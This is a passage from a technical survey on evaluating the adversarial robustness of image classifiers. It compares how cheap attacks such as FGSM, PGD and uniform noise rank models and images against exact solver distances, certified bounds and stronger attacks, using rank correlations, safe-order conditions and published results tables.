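| 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| 7, 6, 5, 4, 28 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0 | −0.2 |

The attack in the top row doubles every distance, a perfectly predictable bias that affects none of the four measures. An evaluator who cares about the size of the distances therefore also has to report the typical overestimate factor. The attack in the middle row orders the images perfectly, but its overestimate factor falls from 5 to 1.25, so a straight line fits poorly. The attack in the bottom row reverses the order of the four fragile images. Its r is still 0.97 because the one robust image lies so far from the others that it almost determines the line.

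R² is useful for correcting a fast attack's distances, because a fitted line can turn them into estimates of the exact ones. Marro and Lombardi used it for this reason. Taking logarithms before fitting makes a twofold error count equally for fragile and robust images. Tau is better for judging how often the fast attack will order two items correctly. Rho penalises one large misplacement more than several small ones. It is usually higher than tau on the same data, so a rho from one paper and a tau from another are not comparable.

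None of these measures focuses on the top of the list, which matters most to someone choosing a model. *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* (2020) ranked 200 network designs with FGSM and with seven steps of PGD. In one setting rho was 0.987 and tau 0.904, but the two rankings shared only three of their top five designs.

Both rankings in that study used the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy is the same whichever attack the evaluator runs, so including it can raise the agreement between the rankings. In another of the study's comparisons, clean accuracy had a tau of 0.72 with the combined FGSM score but only 0.32 with FGSM accuracy alone.

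Images on which the attack never fools the model all tie for the top rank, and models with a robust accuracy of zero all tie for the bottom one. Statistics libraries usually include tau-b, a version of tau that adjusts for ties.

### When a gap is wide enough to trust

An evaluator who knows roughly how much the cheap attack overestimates can tell which of its orderings are safe. Let $a_A = k_A d_A$ and $a_B = k_B d_B$ be the cheap distances of two models, and suppose both overestimate factors lie between $k_{\min}$ and $k_{\max}$. If

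$$\frac{a_A}{a_B} > \frac{k_{\max}}{k_{\min}},$$

then model A really is more robust, because

$$\frac{d_A}{d_B} = \frac{a_A}{a_B} \cdot \frac{k_B}{k_A} > \frac{k_{\max}}{k_{\min}} \cdot \frac{k_{\min}}{k_{\max}} = 1.$$

Suppose the substitute attack overestimates the true distance by a factor between 2 and 3, so the threshold for the ratio is 1.5. If it gives distances of 0.060 for A and 0.035 for B, the ratio is 1.7. The true distance is then at least 0.020 for A and at most 0.0175 for B, so A is more robust. If B's measured distance is 0.045 instead, the ratio is only 1.33. A's true distance could then be from 0.020 to 0.030 and B's from 0.015 to 0.0225, so either could be more robust.

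The condition depends on the ratio of the two bounds, not their size. An attack that overestimates the minimal distortion by a factor of 10 to 11 has a threshold of 1.1, while one that overestimates it by a factor of 1 to 2 has a threshold of 2. The first attack is therefore better for ranking, even though its bias is much larger.

The same argument applies to two images of one model. It also applies to models compared by their mean or median distance, because if every image's factor lies between the bounds, so does the factor for the mean and for the median. These bounds are often wider than necessary for comparing models, since much of the variation between images averages out. To rank models, it is better to compare the mean or median distance under each attack and bound that factor directly.

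Getting the bounds requires running a stronger attack on some of the models. The bounds hold only relative to that attack, and a new model can fall outside them, especially if it was trained differently from the models in the sample.

### Six networks from the DeepFool paper

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published one of the earliest tables that allows this comparison. It gives average ℓ2 distortion relative to the length of the image, with FGSM at the one ε per network that fools 90% of the images. The last column divides the FGSM figure by the DeepFool figure:

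| Network | Dataset | FGSM | DeepFool | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 1.0 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.39 | 0.11 | 3.5 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.023 | 5.2 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.030 | 4.3 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.035 | 0.0027 | 13 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.047 | 0.0019 | 25 |

The two attacks' rankings agree much less within datasets than across all the networks. Across all the networks, r is 0.98, R² is 0.97, rho is 0.94 and tau is 0.87, and the attacks order 14 of the 15 pairs the same way. But 12 of the 15 pairs compare networks trained on different datasets, and few people need to know whether a digit classifier has a larger boundary distance than a photograph classifier. Within datasets, the attacks agree on two of the three pairs, which gives a tau of 0.33. On ImageNet, GoogLeNet appears 34% more robust than CaffeNet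 under FGSM, while CaffeNet appears 42% more robust than GoogLeNet under DeepFool.

Pooling the datasets inflates the agreement because distortion differs so much between them. An evaluator that ordered the datasets correctly but ordered each pair within a dataset at random would average a tau of 0.80. Even if it reversed all three pairs, tau would be 0.60 and rho 0.83.

Part of the difference between datasets comes from the images rather than the networks. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes. It was 0.88 in MNIST, 0.27 in CIFAR-10 and 0.07 in a set of German traffic signs. A change of 0.1 is therefore small for an MNIST digit but larger than the distance between some traffic signs of different classes.

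Applying the safe-order condition would have shown that the ImageNet result was unreliable. Across all six networks, the factors range from 3.5 to 25, so the threshold is 7, and no pair within a dataset reaches it. Across the four small networks, the threshold is about 1.5, which the MNIST pair exceeds with a ratio of 2.6 but the CIFAR-10 pair, at 1.1, does not. FGSM still ordered the CIFAR-10 pair correctly because the network it ranked higher also had the smaller factor, whereas on ImageNet the network it ranked higher had the larger factor.

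The common ε can depend on clean accuracy, which may explain a little of the reversal. If distances are exponentially distributed, GoogLeNet's higher clean accuracy would raise its ε by about 10%, but its factor is 90% larger than CaffeNet's.

An evaluator with several datasets should compute and report tau separately for each. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) covers 6,466 network designs, each trained on three datasets, but reports rank correlations between attacks only for CIFAR-10.

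The same caution applies to images pooled from several models, where tau can be too high or too low. If the typical factor differs between models, tau for the pooled images can be well below 1 even when the two rankings agree perfectly within each model.

### Matching the norms

FGSM changes almost every pixel value by ε, so its perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the number of pixel values. At ε = 0.03, this norm is about 0.84 for an MNIST digit, 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 11.6 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet image.

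Within one dataset $\sqrt{n}$ is constant, so ranking models by the ℓ2 length of FGSM's perturbations is nearly the same as ranking them by ε. The FGSM column in the DeepFool table is therefore nearly an ℓ∞ ranking, written in ℓ2 units and placed next to a true ℓ2 ranking. Across datasets, dividing the perturbation's ℓ2 length by the image's removes most of the effect of $n$, since the image's length also grows with $\sqrt{n}$. Dong, Fu and colleagues divided ℓ2 distances by $\sqrt{n}$ on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, because their models took inputs of different sizes.

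Two attacks that both find the minimal distortion can still rank models in opposite orders if they use different norms. Suppose two linear classifiers take inputs of two pixels. Model A has weights (1, 0) and a margin of 1, and model B has weights (0.8, 0.6) and a margin of 1.2. The ℓ2 distances are 1 for A and 1.2 for B, but the ℓ∞ distances are 1 for A and 1.2/1.4 = 0.86 for B. Risse and colleagues prove that changing the norm multiplies all the distances of a linear two-class model by one constant. The constant differs between models, so their order can change.

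Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, measured the mismatch on a linear model that tells 3s from 7s. FGSM at ε = 0.25 produced an error rate of 59.1% with an average ℓ2 distortion of 4.57%. A step along the gradient itself, clipped to the same ε, produced an error rate of 58.9% with a distortion of 4.00%. Using FGSM's ℓ2 length as an estimate of the minimal ℓ2 distortion would therefore have given a value at least 14% too high, even though FGSM is the strongest possible ℓ∞ attack on that model.

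For deep networks, *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* compares median distances over 200 designs that share one set of trained weights. DeepFool in ℓ∞ had a tau of 0.72 with BIM in ℓ∞, which means the two attacks ranked about 86% of pairs of designs in the same order. With BIM in ℓ2, tau was 0.64 and the agreement was about 82%.

The effect can be far larger when the models differ more. Scionis and colleagues scored 20 CIFAR-10 defences in each norm by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. Computing rho between their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ rankings gives 0.05, or almost no agreement. The top model in ℓ∞ ranks 16th in ℓ2. Some of these models were trained against ℓ2 or other attacks, but even among the 12 trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, rho is 0.46. For the ten ImageNet models, all trained against ℓ∞ attacks, it is 0.90. These rankings come from strong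 attack ensembles, so the disagreement comes from differences between the models, and a better attack would not remove it.

Measuring distortion in the norm an attack was designed for does not guarantee that its factor will vary less between networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also reported ℓ∞ distances for their four small networks. FGSM's factors are 2.6, 2.8, 3.0 and 1.9 in ℓ∞, compared with 3.5 to 5.2 in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ factors are smaller, but in both norms the largest is about one and a half times the smallest. FGSM orders all six pairs of networks correctly in both norms.

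### A distance or an accuracy at one ε

Researchers most often summarise a model's robustness by its mean or median distance or by its robust accuracy at a chosen ε. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists these incompatible criteria among the obstacles to comparing published attacks. The choice of criterion can also change how models rank under the same attack.

Dong and colleagues reported both the median ℓ∞ distance and the accuracy at ε = 8/255 for eight CIFAR-10 models. These are four of their results for BIM:

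| Model | Accuracy without attack | Median distance | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | 86.1% | 0.018 | 23.5% |
| Convex | 66.3% | 0.016 | 34.3% |
| ResNet-56 | 92.6% | 0.002 | 0.0% |
| DeepDefense | 79.7% | 0.001 | 0.0% |

RSE, which adds random noise inside the network, has the larger median distance, but Convex, which trains for provable robustness, has the higher accuracy under attack. The two measures also disagree under FGSM, so the disagreement comes from the choice of summary. If misclassified images count as distance zero, the median distance is the ε at which accuracy falls to 50%. RSE starts with higher accuracy and falls to 50% at a larger ε, but then loses accuracy faster, and Convex is ahead by 8/255 (0.031). Of the two measures, only the median distance ranks ResNet-56 and DeepDefense, because both have zero accuracy at 8/255.

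The mean uses every image but is sensitive to a few very large distances, including those where the attack did badly. *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* uses the median for this reason. An evaluator has to use the same summary for both attacks, because otherwise the rank correlation reflects both the weakness of the substitute attack and the difference between two definitions of robustness.

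### Curves that cross

RSE and Convex swap ranks because their curves of robust accuracy against ε cross. If one model's curve is higher than another's at every ε, that model ranks at least as high by mean distortion, median distortion and accuracy at any ε. If the curves cross, the order depends on which measure or which ε is used.

Different summaries of the same distances can rank two models differently. For example, half the images of model A might lie at a distance of 0.005 and half at 0.03, while all the images of model B lie at 0.015. Robust accuracy is then 50% for A and 100% for B at ε = 0.01, but 50% for A and zero for B at ε = 0.02. A has the higher mean distance, at 0.0175 against 0.015. Capping all distances at 0.02 reverses that order, with means of 0.0125 for A and 0.015 for B.

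Risse and colleagues proved that two classifiers' robustness curves can cross any number of times. For any two disjoint finite sets of ε values, they construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every ε in the first set and the second is more robust at every ε in the second set.

They found crossings among real models too. On CIFAR-10 they used PGD to compare four networks trained for robustness, and the share of images on which each network erred was:

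| ε | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Maximum margin | Universal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training has the lowest error at ε = 1/255 and the highest at ε = 8/255. The models and the attack are the same at both values, but tau between the two rankings is −0.33. Risse and colleagues surveyed 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 reported a single ε.

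Rankings of newer models also change with ε. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at ten values of ε in ℓ2, 17 moved by at least five places. But Jung and colleagues found higher rank correlations between different values of ε under one attack than between different attacks. Their networks all had the same ordinary training, which may have made crossings less important.

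A ranking at exactly the ε that a model trained against may overstate that model's robustness. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two margin-trained models changed slope at roughly that value, which could mean that training had pushed many images just beyond it.

The area under the curve always ranks the two models, but it averages over ε and so does not show where their curves cross. Plotting the curves shows where they cross and whether that point falls in the range of ε that matters for the application. If the safe-order condition holds at every percentile of the distances, with factor bounds that apply to every image, the true curves do not cross.

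### How much a few models can show

A correlation over thousands of images is usually precise, but one over a handful of models is not. A common approximation transforms rho to

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and transforms the two ends back. For a measured rho of 0.90, the 95% confidence interval is then roughly:

| Number of items | Interval |
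|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 to 0.91 |

The approximation is crude for six items, so it is better to count the possible orders. Six networks have 720 orders, and only six of them have at most one pair reversed. A tau as high as the 0.87 in the DeepFool table would therefore arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But this calculation includes orders in which FGSM ranks the datasets wrongly. If the order of the datasets is fixed and only the order of the two networks within each dataset is left to chance, at least two of the three pairs will be correct half the time.

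The formula also assumes that the models are independent, but many are variants of one another. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tests whether a measurement from ten-step PGD predicts how much robustness 42 encoders lose when PGD runs for 200 steps. Rho was 0.81, for which the formula would give an interval of 0.67 to 0.89. The paper instead uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly resampled whole families of related encoders with replacement and recomputed rho each time. This gave a much wider interval of 0.42 to 0.95.

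Testing more images does not narrow that interval much, because the interval reflects the choice of models. More images do help show whether the order of two particular models is real. To check this, an evaluator can draw many bootstrap samples of images, use the same images for both models and both attacks, and count how often the order under each attack reverses. If the order under the stronger attack reverses in a third of the samples, the substitute attack's disagreement on that pair is weak evidence against the substitute.

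## Agreement input by input, checked against exact distances

Two attacks can agree closely and both be wrong, because they can miss the same nearby adversarial examples. Exact distances avoid this, but exact solvers finish only on small networks. Marro and Lombardi ran the most direct test, comparing seven attacks with exact ℓ∞ distances on 18 such networks.

### Eighteen small networks

The study used 2,241 test images from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10. For each dataset, it used three architectures, each trained in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and "ReLU training", which adds pruning and a penalty that discourages ReLUs from switching on and off near an image. With fewer ReLUs switching, the exact distances are easier to compute.

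The networks have 1,922 to 79,510 parameters, and five of the six architectures have only one hidden layer. Their accuracy without an attack was 84 to 96% on MNIST and 32 to 56% on CIFAR-10, well below what larger networks achieve.

The exact distances came from MIPVerify, the mixed-integer solver that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Marro and Lombardi started it from the smallest distance any attack had found and allowed up to two hours for each main run. The project took about 45,000 core-hours. They also ran the attacks with lighter settings, which took about eight hours on one desktop computer with a graphics card.

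The tables below give averages over the nine networks for each dataset. "Excess" is the percentage by which the attack's mean distance exceeds the exact mean, so an excess of 44% means the attack overestimates the mean by a factor of 1.44. R² is computed between the attack's distances and the exact ones within each network. "Fooled" is the share of images on which the attack found any error, with the lighter settings listed first.

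MNIST:

| Attack | Excess, lighter | R², lighter | Excess, heavier | R², heavier | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 11.7% | 0.965 | 10.9% | 0.966 | 100%, 100% |
| PGD | 16.2% | 0.905 | 11.0% | 0.975 | 100%, 100% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.7% | 0.812 | 18.5% | 0.812 | 99.99%, 99.99% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 0.923 | 21.6% | 0.923 | 100%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 22.6% | 0.904 | 17.5% | 0.910 | 100%, 100% |
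| FGSM | 44.4% | 0.761 | 44.4% | 0.761 | 99.7%, 99.7% |
| Uniform noise | 522% | 0.484 | 414% | 0.623 | 98.7%, 99.5% |

CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Excess, lighter | R², lighter | Excess, heavier | R², heavier | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 6.1% | 0.989 | 6.1% | 0.989 | 100%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.4% | 0.923 | 10.7% | 0.926 | 99.89%, 99.98% |
| BIM | 19.2% | 0.954 | 20.0% | 0.934 | 100%, 92.0% |
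| PGD | 20.2% | 0.947 | 19.4% | 0.952 | 100%, 100% |
| FGSM | 31.8% | 0.847 | 31.8% | 0.847 | 100%, 100% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 50.6% | 0.615 | 509% | 0.174 | 100%, 100% |
| Uniform noise | 1,618% | 0.853 | 1,207% | 0.910 | 99.85%, 99.99% |

### FGSM and BIM against the exact distances

FGSM's overestimate factors of 1.44 and 1.32 are far smaller than the factors of 3.5 to 25 in the DeepFool paper. Marro and Lombardi searched for a separate ε for each image and measured distortion in ℓ∞, FGSM's own norm. Their shallow networks, which are closer to linear, probably also reduced the overestimate.

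R² can be translated roughly into the share of image pairs that an attack puts in the right order. If both lists of distances followed bell curves with correlation $r$, that share would be

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

By this formula, FGSM would order about 84% of pairs correctly on MNIST and 87% on CIFAR-10, and BIM with the lighter settings would order 94% and 93% correctly. These shares are only a guide, because real distances are not bell-shaped and a few very large errors can lower R² while leaving most of the order intact. Marro and Lombardi do not report rank correlations, but UG100 and their models are public, so anyone can compute these correlations or test a new attack without running a solver.

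BIM's distances had a higher R² with the exact distances than those of Carlini-Wagner, a far more elaborate attack, on both datasets and under both settings. On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner's distances were closer in size to the exact ones, especially with the heavier settings, but their less regular relation to the exact distances makes the attack the weaker choice for ranking images. This result covers only ℓ∞ and an implementation that Marro and Lombardi wrote themselves. BIM also took considerable computation, even with the lighter settings.

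More computation did not reliably help. BIM's heavier CIFAR-10 setting fooled only 92% of the images, probably because its total movement was limited to 0.05. Brendel-Bethge did much worse on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 iterations than with 200, probably again because of the step size, which was a hundred times smaller in the longer runs.

DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10. Marro and Lombardi also tested limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 calls to the model, and found that DeepFool gave adequate results within very few calls. Its linear approximation suits a network with one hidden layer, but it may be less successful on deeper networks, as the weak result of one library's version in AttackBench suggests.

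These R² values all describe agreement within one network, but for ranking networks, the variation in excess between them matters more. On MNIST, FGSM's excess had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points across the nine networks, so one standard deviation either side of the mean covers FGSM distances from 1.29 to 1.60 times the exact distance. By the safe-order condition, the order of two networks within that range is certain only if their FGSM distances differ by a factor of at least 1.25. For BIM with the lighter settings, the factor is about 1.08. On CIFAR-10, the factors are about 1.18 for FGSM and 1.10 for BIM.

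### Why random noise can track the boundary

Uniform noise adds random changes within ε and checks whether any of them causes an error, so it is not really an attack. On CIFAR-10, with 8,000 draws, its mean distance was about 13 times the exact one, yet its R² was 0.91, higher than FGSM's 0.85.

A linear two-class model shows how this can happen. Let the margin be $m$ and the weights $w$. Independent uniform noise of up to ε per pixel changes the margin by a random amount with standard deviation $\varepsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt{3}$. Suppose the most harmful of the draws lies $z$ standard deviations from the mean. Noise then reaches the boundary when $\varepsilon = \sqrt{3}\,m/(z\|w\|_2)$, while the exact distance is $m/\|w\|_1$. The overestimate factor is

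$$\frac{\sqrt{3}\,\|w\|_1}{z\,\|w\|_2}.$$

The margin cancels, so the factor is almost the same for every image, apart from random variation in the draws. With 8,000 draws, $z$ is about 3.8. If the weights follow a bell curve, the factor is about 20 for a CIFAR-10 image and 10 for an MNIST digit, compared with measured factors of 13 and 5. The formula also predicts that using 200 draws, where $z$ is about 2.7, would raise the factor by about 40%, but it rose by 31% on CIFAR-10 and 21% on MNIST.

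*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) uses an image's distance to the decision boundary to guess whether the image was in a model's training data, and reports that even crude distance estimates from Gaussian noise can work nearly as well as better ones. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) measures the share of all changes within ε that cause an error. The largest ε at which this share stays negligible correlates highly with the smallest distance that strong attacks find.

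Noise is still a poor substitute for FGSM. It needs thousands of forward passes at each ε, and on MNIST its R² was only 0.62 with 8,000 draws. On CIFAR-10, however, its overestimate was very large but fairly predictable.

### Pools of attacks

Marro and Lombardi also kept the smallest distance that any of the seven attacks found for each image. The results were much closer to exact than those of most single attacks:

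| Dataset and settings | Excess | R² | Within 1/255 of exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, lighter | 4.65% | 0.990 | 77.8% |
| MNIST, heavier | 4.09% | 0.992 | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10, lighter | 2.04% | 0.998 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, heavier | 2.21% | 0.997 | 98.4% |

The last column overstates how well the attacks do on CIFAR-10 compared with MNIST, because many CIFAR-10 distances are only a few 8-bit steps. Even FGSM came within 1/255 of the exact distance on 69% of the CIFAR-10 images.

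The pool did worst on an adversarially trained MNIST network with 3,098 parameters, where it overestimated distances by 8.8% with the heavier settings and 9.5% with the lighter ones. Fewer than half the distances were within 1/255 of exact, though the R² was still about 0.98. In all six architectures, the pool overestimated more on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. This makes adversarial training look slightly more effective than it is, but it biases the ratio of the two networks' mean distances by at most about 4%.

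Removing FGSM from the pool, alone or together with uniform noise, changed none of the published averages for either dataset or either group of settings. FGSM is therefore not useful as an extra check after the stronger attacks, although it may still be useful where running them is impractical.

Brendel-Bethge, by contrast, had one of the lowest R² values on each dataset when used alone, but removing it increased the excess more than removing any other attack in three of the four pools. On MNIST with the heavier settings, the excess rose from 4.1% to 6.8%. Brendel-Bethge came within 1/255 of the exact distance on more MNIST images than any other single attack, so its poor average probably reflects large failures on a minority of images. Such failures matter less in a pool, which keeps only the smallest distance for each image.

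Two attacks were nearly enough to approximate the exact distances. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool and Brendel-Bethge with the lighter settings had an excess of 2.5% and an R² of 0.995. On MNIST, BIM and Brendel-Bethge had an excess of 6.1% and an R² of 0.980. Marro and Lombardi also used quantile regression to correct the pool's estimates.

### Proven minima for ten digits

The earlier test by Carlini and colleagues is much smaller, with ten digits and nine target labels each, but it shows more clearly where a strong attack goes wrong. They compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with exact distances from the Reluplex solver, on a fully connected MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units and on an adversarially trained copy.

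The results below cover only the cases that Reluplex finished:

| Network | Norm | Finished | Carlini-Wagner | Proven minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

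The individual gaps of 30 or 40% (overestimates by factors of 1.43 and 1.67) clustered by image. If the attack did badly on a digit with one target label, it often did badly with the others too. For a digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the proven minimum distances were 21 to 47% smaller than those the attack found.

Clustered errors make rankings of images by robustness less reliable. If the errors were independent, a good result for one target could offset a bad result for another in the untargeted distance. When they cluster, the whole image can look too robust. Where gradient descent started in the wrong direction, a small initial step towards the proven minimum fixed the problem. Random steps did not help much, so random restarts may not either.

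The comparison between the two networks was much more accurate. On the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both, adversarial training raised the mean exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Carlini-Wagner gave 0.042 and 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack's relative errors were similar on both networks, so they almost cancelled out in the ratio. Adversarial training nevertheless reduced the exact distance in seven of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average.

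### The images that solvers leave out

Both tests measure accuracy only on cases that the solver finished, which may also be easier for the attacks. Marro and Lombardi excluded an average of 12% of cases on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. The share ranged from zero for the smallest CIFAR-10 architecture to 44% for an ordinary network with 11,330 parameters.

In the figures from Carlini and colleagues, the unfinished cases tend to be those with larger attack distances. On the ordinary network, the mean Carlini-Wagner distance was 0.042 for the 38 finished ℓ∞ cases and 0.063 for all 90, so the 52 unfinished cases averaged about 0.078, almost twice as much. If attacks overestimate distance more on images far from the boundary, excluding the unfinished cases makes the attacks look more accurate than they are.

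Tjeng and colleagues attacked MNIST networks using PGD with one random start and grouped the images by their exact distance to the nearest fooling image. PGD nearly always succeeded when this distance was much smaller than ε, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. An evaluator searching for the smallest successful ε has to test values close to the exact distance, where PGD will often fail and succeed only at a larger ε.

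For inputs at the same exact distance from the decision boundary, PGD also failed more often on networks trained to resist a larger ε. A low-compute attack can therefore make a model with stronger robust training look more robust than another model, even when their boundary distances are equal.

### Larger networks at a fixed ε

Determining whether an error exists within a given ε is easier than finding the minimal distance, so Tjeng and colleagues could test networks with up to 107,496 ReLUs, far more than in UG100. The next table covers networks trained for provable robustness at the ε shown. Error rates include images that the network misclassifies without an attack. The last column counts only correctly classified images that have an error within ε, and gives the share for which PGD found none. Where the table gives a range, the solver ran out of time on some images.

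| Network | ReLUs | ε | Error under PGD | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 4,804 | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST, small | 4,804 | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST, small | 4,804 | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST, small | 4,804 | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| MNIST, large | 48,064 | 0.3 | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 6,244 | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
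| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

PGD's error rate on the residual CIFAR-10 network is only about one percentage point too low, partly because the network already misclassifies 73% of images without an attack. PGD missed about a fifth of the correctly classified images that it could have made the network misclassify.

The misses did not necessarily change how models ranked. Tjeng and colleagues tested five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, and PGD ranked nine of the ten pairs correctly. The solver's bounds do not settle the order of the remaining pair. At ε = 0.3, PGD correctly found the large MNIST network more robust than the small one, but it overstated the difference in their error rates as 3.0 percentage points, when the true figure was about 1.6.

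A better attack can close much of the gap. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, attacked three of the same networks using PGD with five random starts. They then added corrections, such as aiming at the second most likely class when the loss is close to zero and smoothing the ReLUs when computing gradients. Robust accuracy came out as follows:

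| Network | PGD, Tjeng and colleagues | PGD, five starts | PGD with corrections | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large | 80.30% | 78.96% | 77.35% | 75.81–75.88% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 51.77% | 51.76% | 51.18% | 49.80–50.16% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 23.48% | 23.49% | 22.86% | 22.40–22.71% |

On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the corrections helped but the extra starts did not. All three networks were trained for provable robustness, which may make them easier for both solvers and attacks than other networks of the same size.

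### Certified bounds as a substitute for exact answers

For larger networks, evaluators can compare an attack with a certified bound instead. A certifier proves that some images have no error within ε, and an attack finds errors on others. If the share of certified images nearly equals the share that survives the attack, both must be close to the true robust accuracy. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026), verified accuracy almost reaches the upper limit set by PGD on two small MNIST networks in ℓ2.

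A wide gap between the certified bound and the attack's result is weak evidence about the attack, because the certifier may cause most of it. On Tjeng and colleagues' small MNIST networks, a perfect attack would appear to overestimate the distance by a factor of more than two if the best certified ℓ∞ bound were taken as exact. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) compares certified bounds on the margin with PGD's results in ℓ2 for three networks of increasing size. An older certifier, α-CROWN, gave extremely loose bounds in almost all cases, especially on the largest network. SDP-CROWN narrowed the gap significantly on the same networks with the same attack.

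Certified bounds can also distort a comparison between models. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that a complete verifier often finds models trained with PGD robust, while common incomplete verifiers fail to certify some of the same inputs. A model trained with one certifier's approximation can also score lower under another certifier. If a low-compute attack and certified distances rank models differently, the certifier may therefore be the cause.

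For networks with millions of units, the only practical way to check an attack is often to compare it with another attack. Croce and colleagues did this on networks with up to 2.8 million units, and in most cases their linear-region attack was at least as good as the best of PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

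## Agreement across models and datasets

For larger networks, the best evidence on how well two attacks agree would be a table of the distortion each attack found on many models, using one dataset and one norm. Published tables of this kind are small, and the larger studies report robust accuracy at a fixed ε instead.

### Eighteen ImageNet models

Su and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet models with accuracies from 41.5% to 82.7%. They drew 1,000 validation images, left out the ones each model misclassified, and aimed the attacks at a random wrong class. They searched over ε for BIM and recorded the ℓ∞ distortion, and they searched over the constant for Carlini-Wagner and recorded the ℓ2 distortion. Both attacks succeeded on nearly every image for every model.

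More accurate models tended to have smaller distortions under both attacks. Su and colleagues fitted these lines, where "error" is one minus accuracy:

$$\text{BIM, } \ell_\infty: \; \big(2.9 \ln(\text{error}) + 6.2\big) \times 10^{-2}, \qquad \text{Carlini-Wagner, } \ell_2: \; \big(1.1 \ln(\text{error}) + 2.1\big) \times 10^{-5}.$$

Halving a model's error lowers the BIM line by 0.02, about half its value for AlexNet, the oldest of the models. They fitted the lines to only six models, for which they give these values:

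| Model | Error | BIM line (ℓ∞) | Carlini-Wagner line (ℓ2, in hundred-thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.1% | 0.038 | 1.17 |
| VGG 19 | 28.9% | 0.026 | 0.73 |
| VGG 16 | 28.5% | 0.026 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 22.2% | 0.018 | 0.44 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 19.6% | 0.015 | 0.31 |
| NASNet | 17.3% | 0.011 | 0.17 |

The two columns would rank any set of models in the same order because both lines rise with error. Any disagreement between the attacks would appear only in the scatter of the measured distortions around the lines. Su and colleagues published the distortions as scatter plots and did not report a rank correlation.

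The choice of the six models also favours agreement. They form the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model beats any of them on both accuracy and distortion. Of any two models on the frontier, the more accurate one must have the smaller distortion. If the same six are on the frontier under both attacks, the attacks therefore agree on the order of all 15 pairs among them. But 18 models make 153 pairs, and a shared frontier constrains the order of the other 138 much less.

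The difference in norms further weakens the comparison. Because the models take inputs of different sizes, Su and colleagues divided the ℓ2 distortions by the number of pixels. Dividing by the square root of that number would have corrected for input size, but their method makes models with larger inputs look less robust. Going from 224 to 299 pixels per side would lower the normalized distortion by 25% with no change in robustness. This bias would disappear if they had divided the squared ℓ2 distortion instead, but the description does not suggest that they did.

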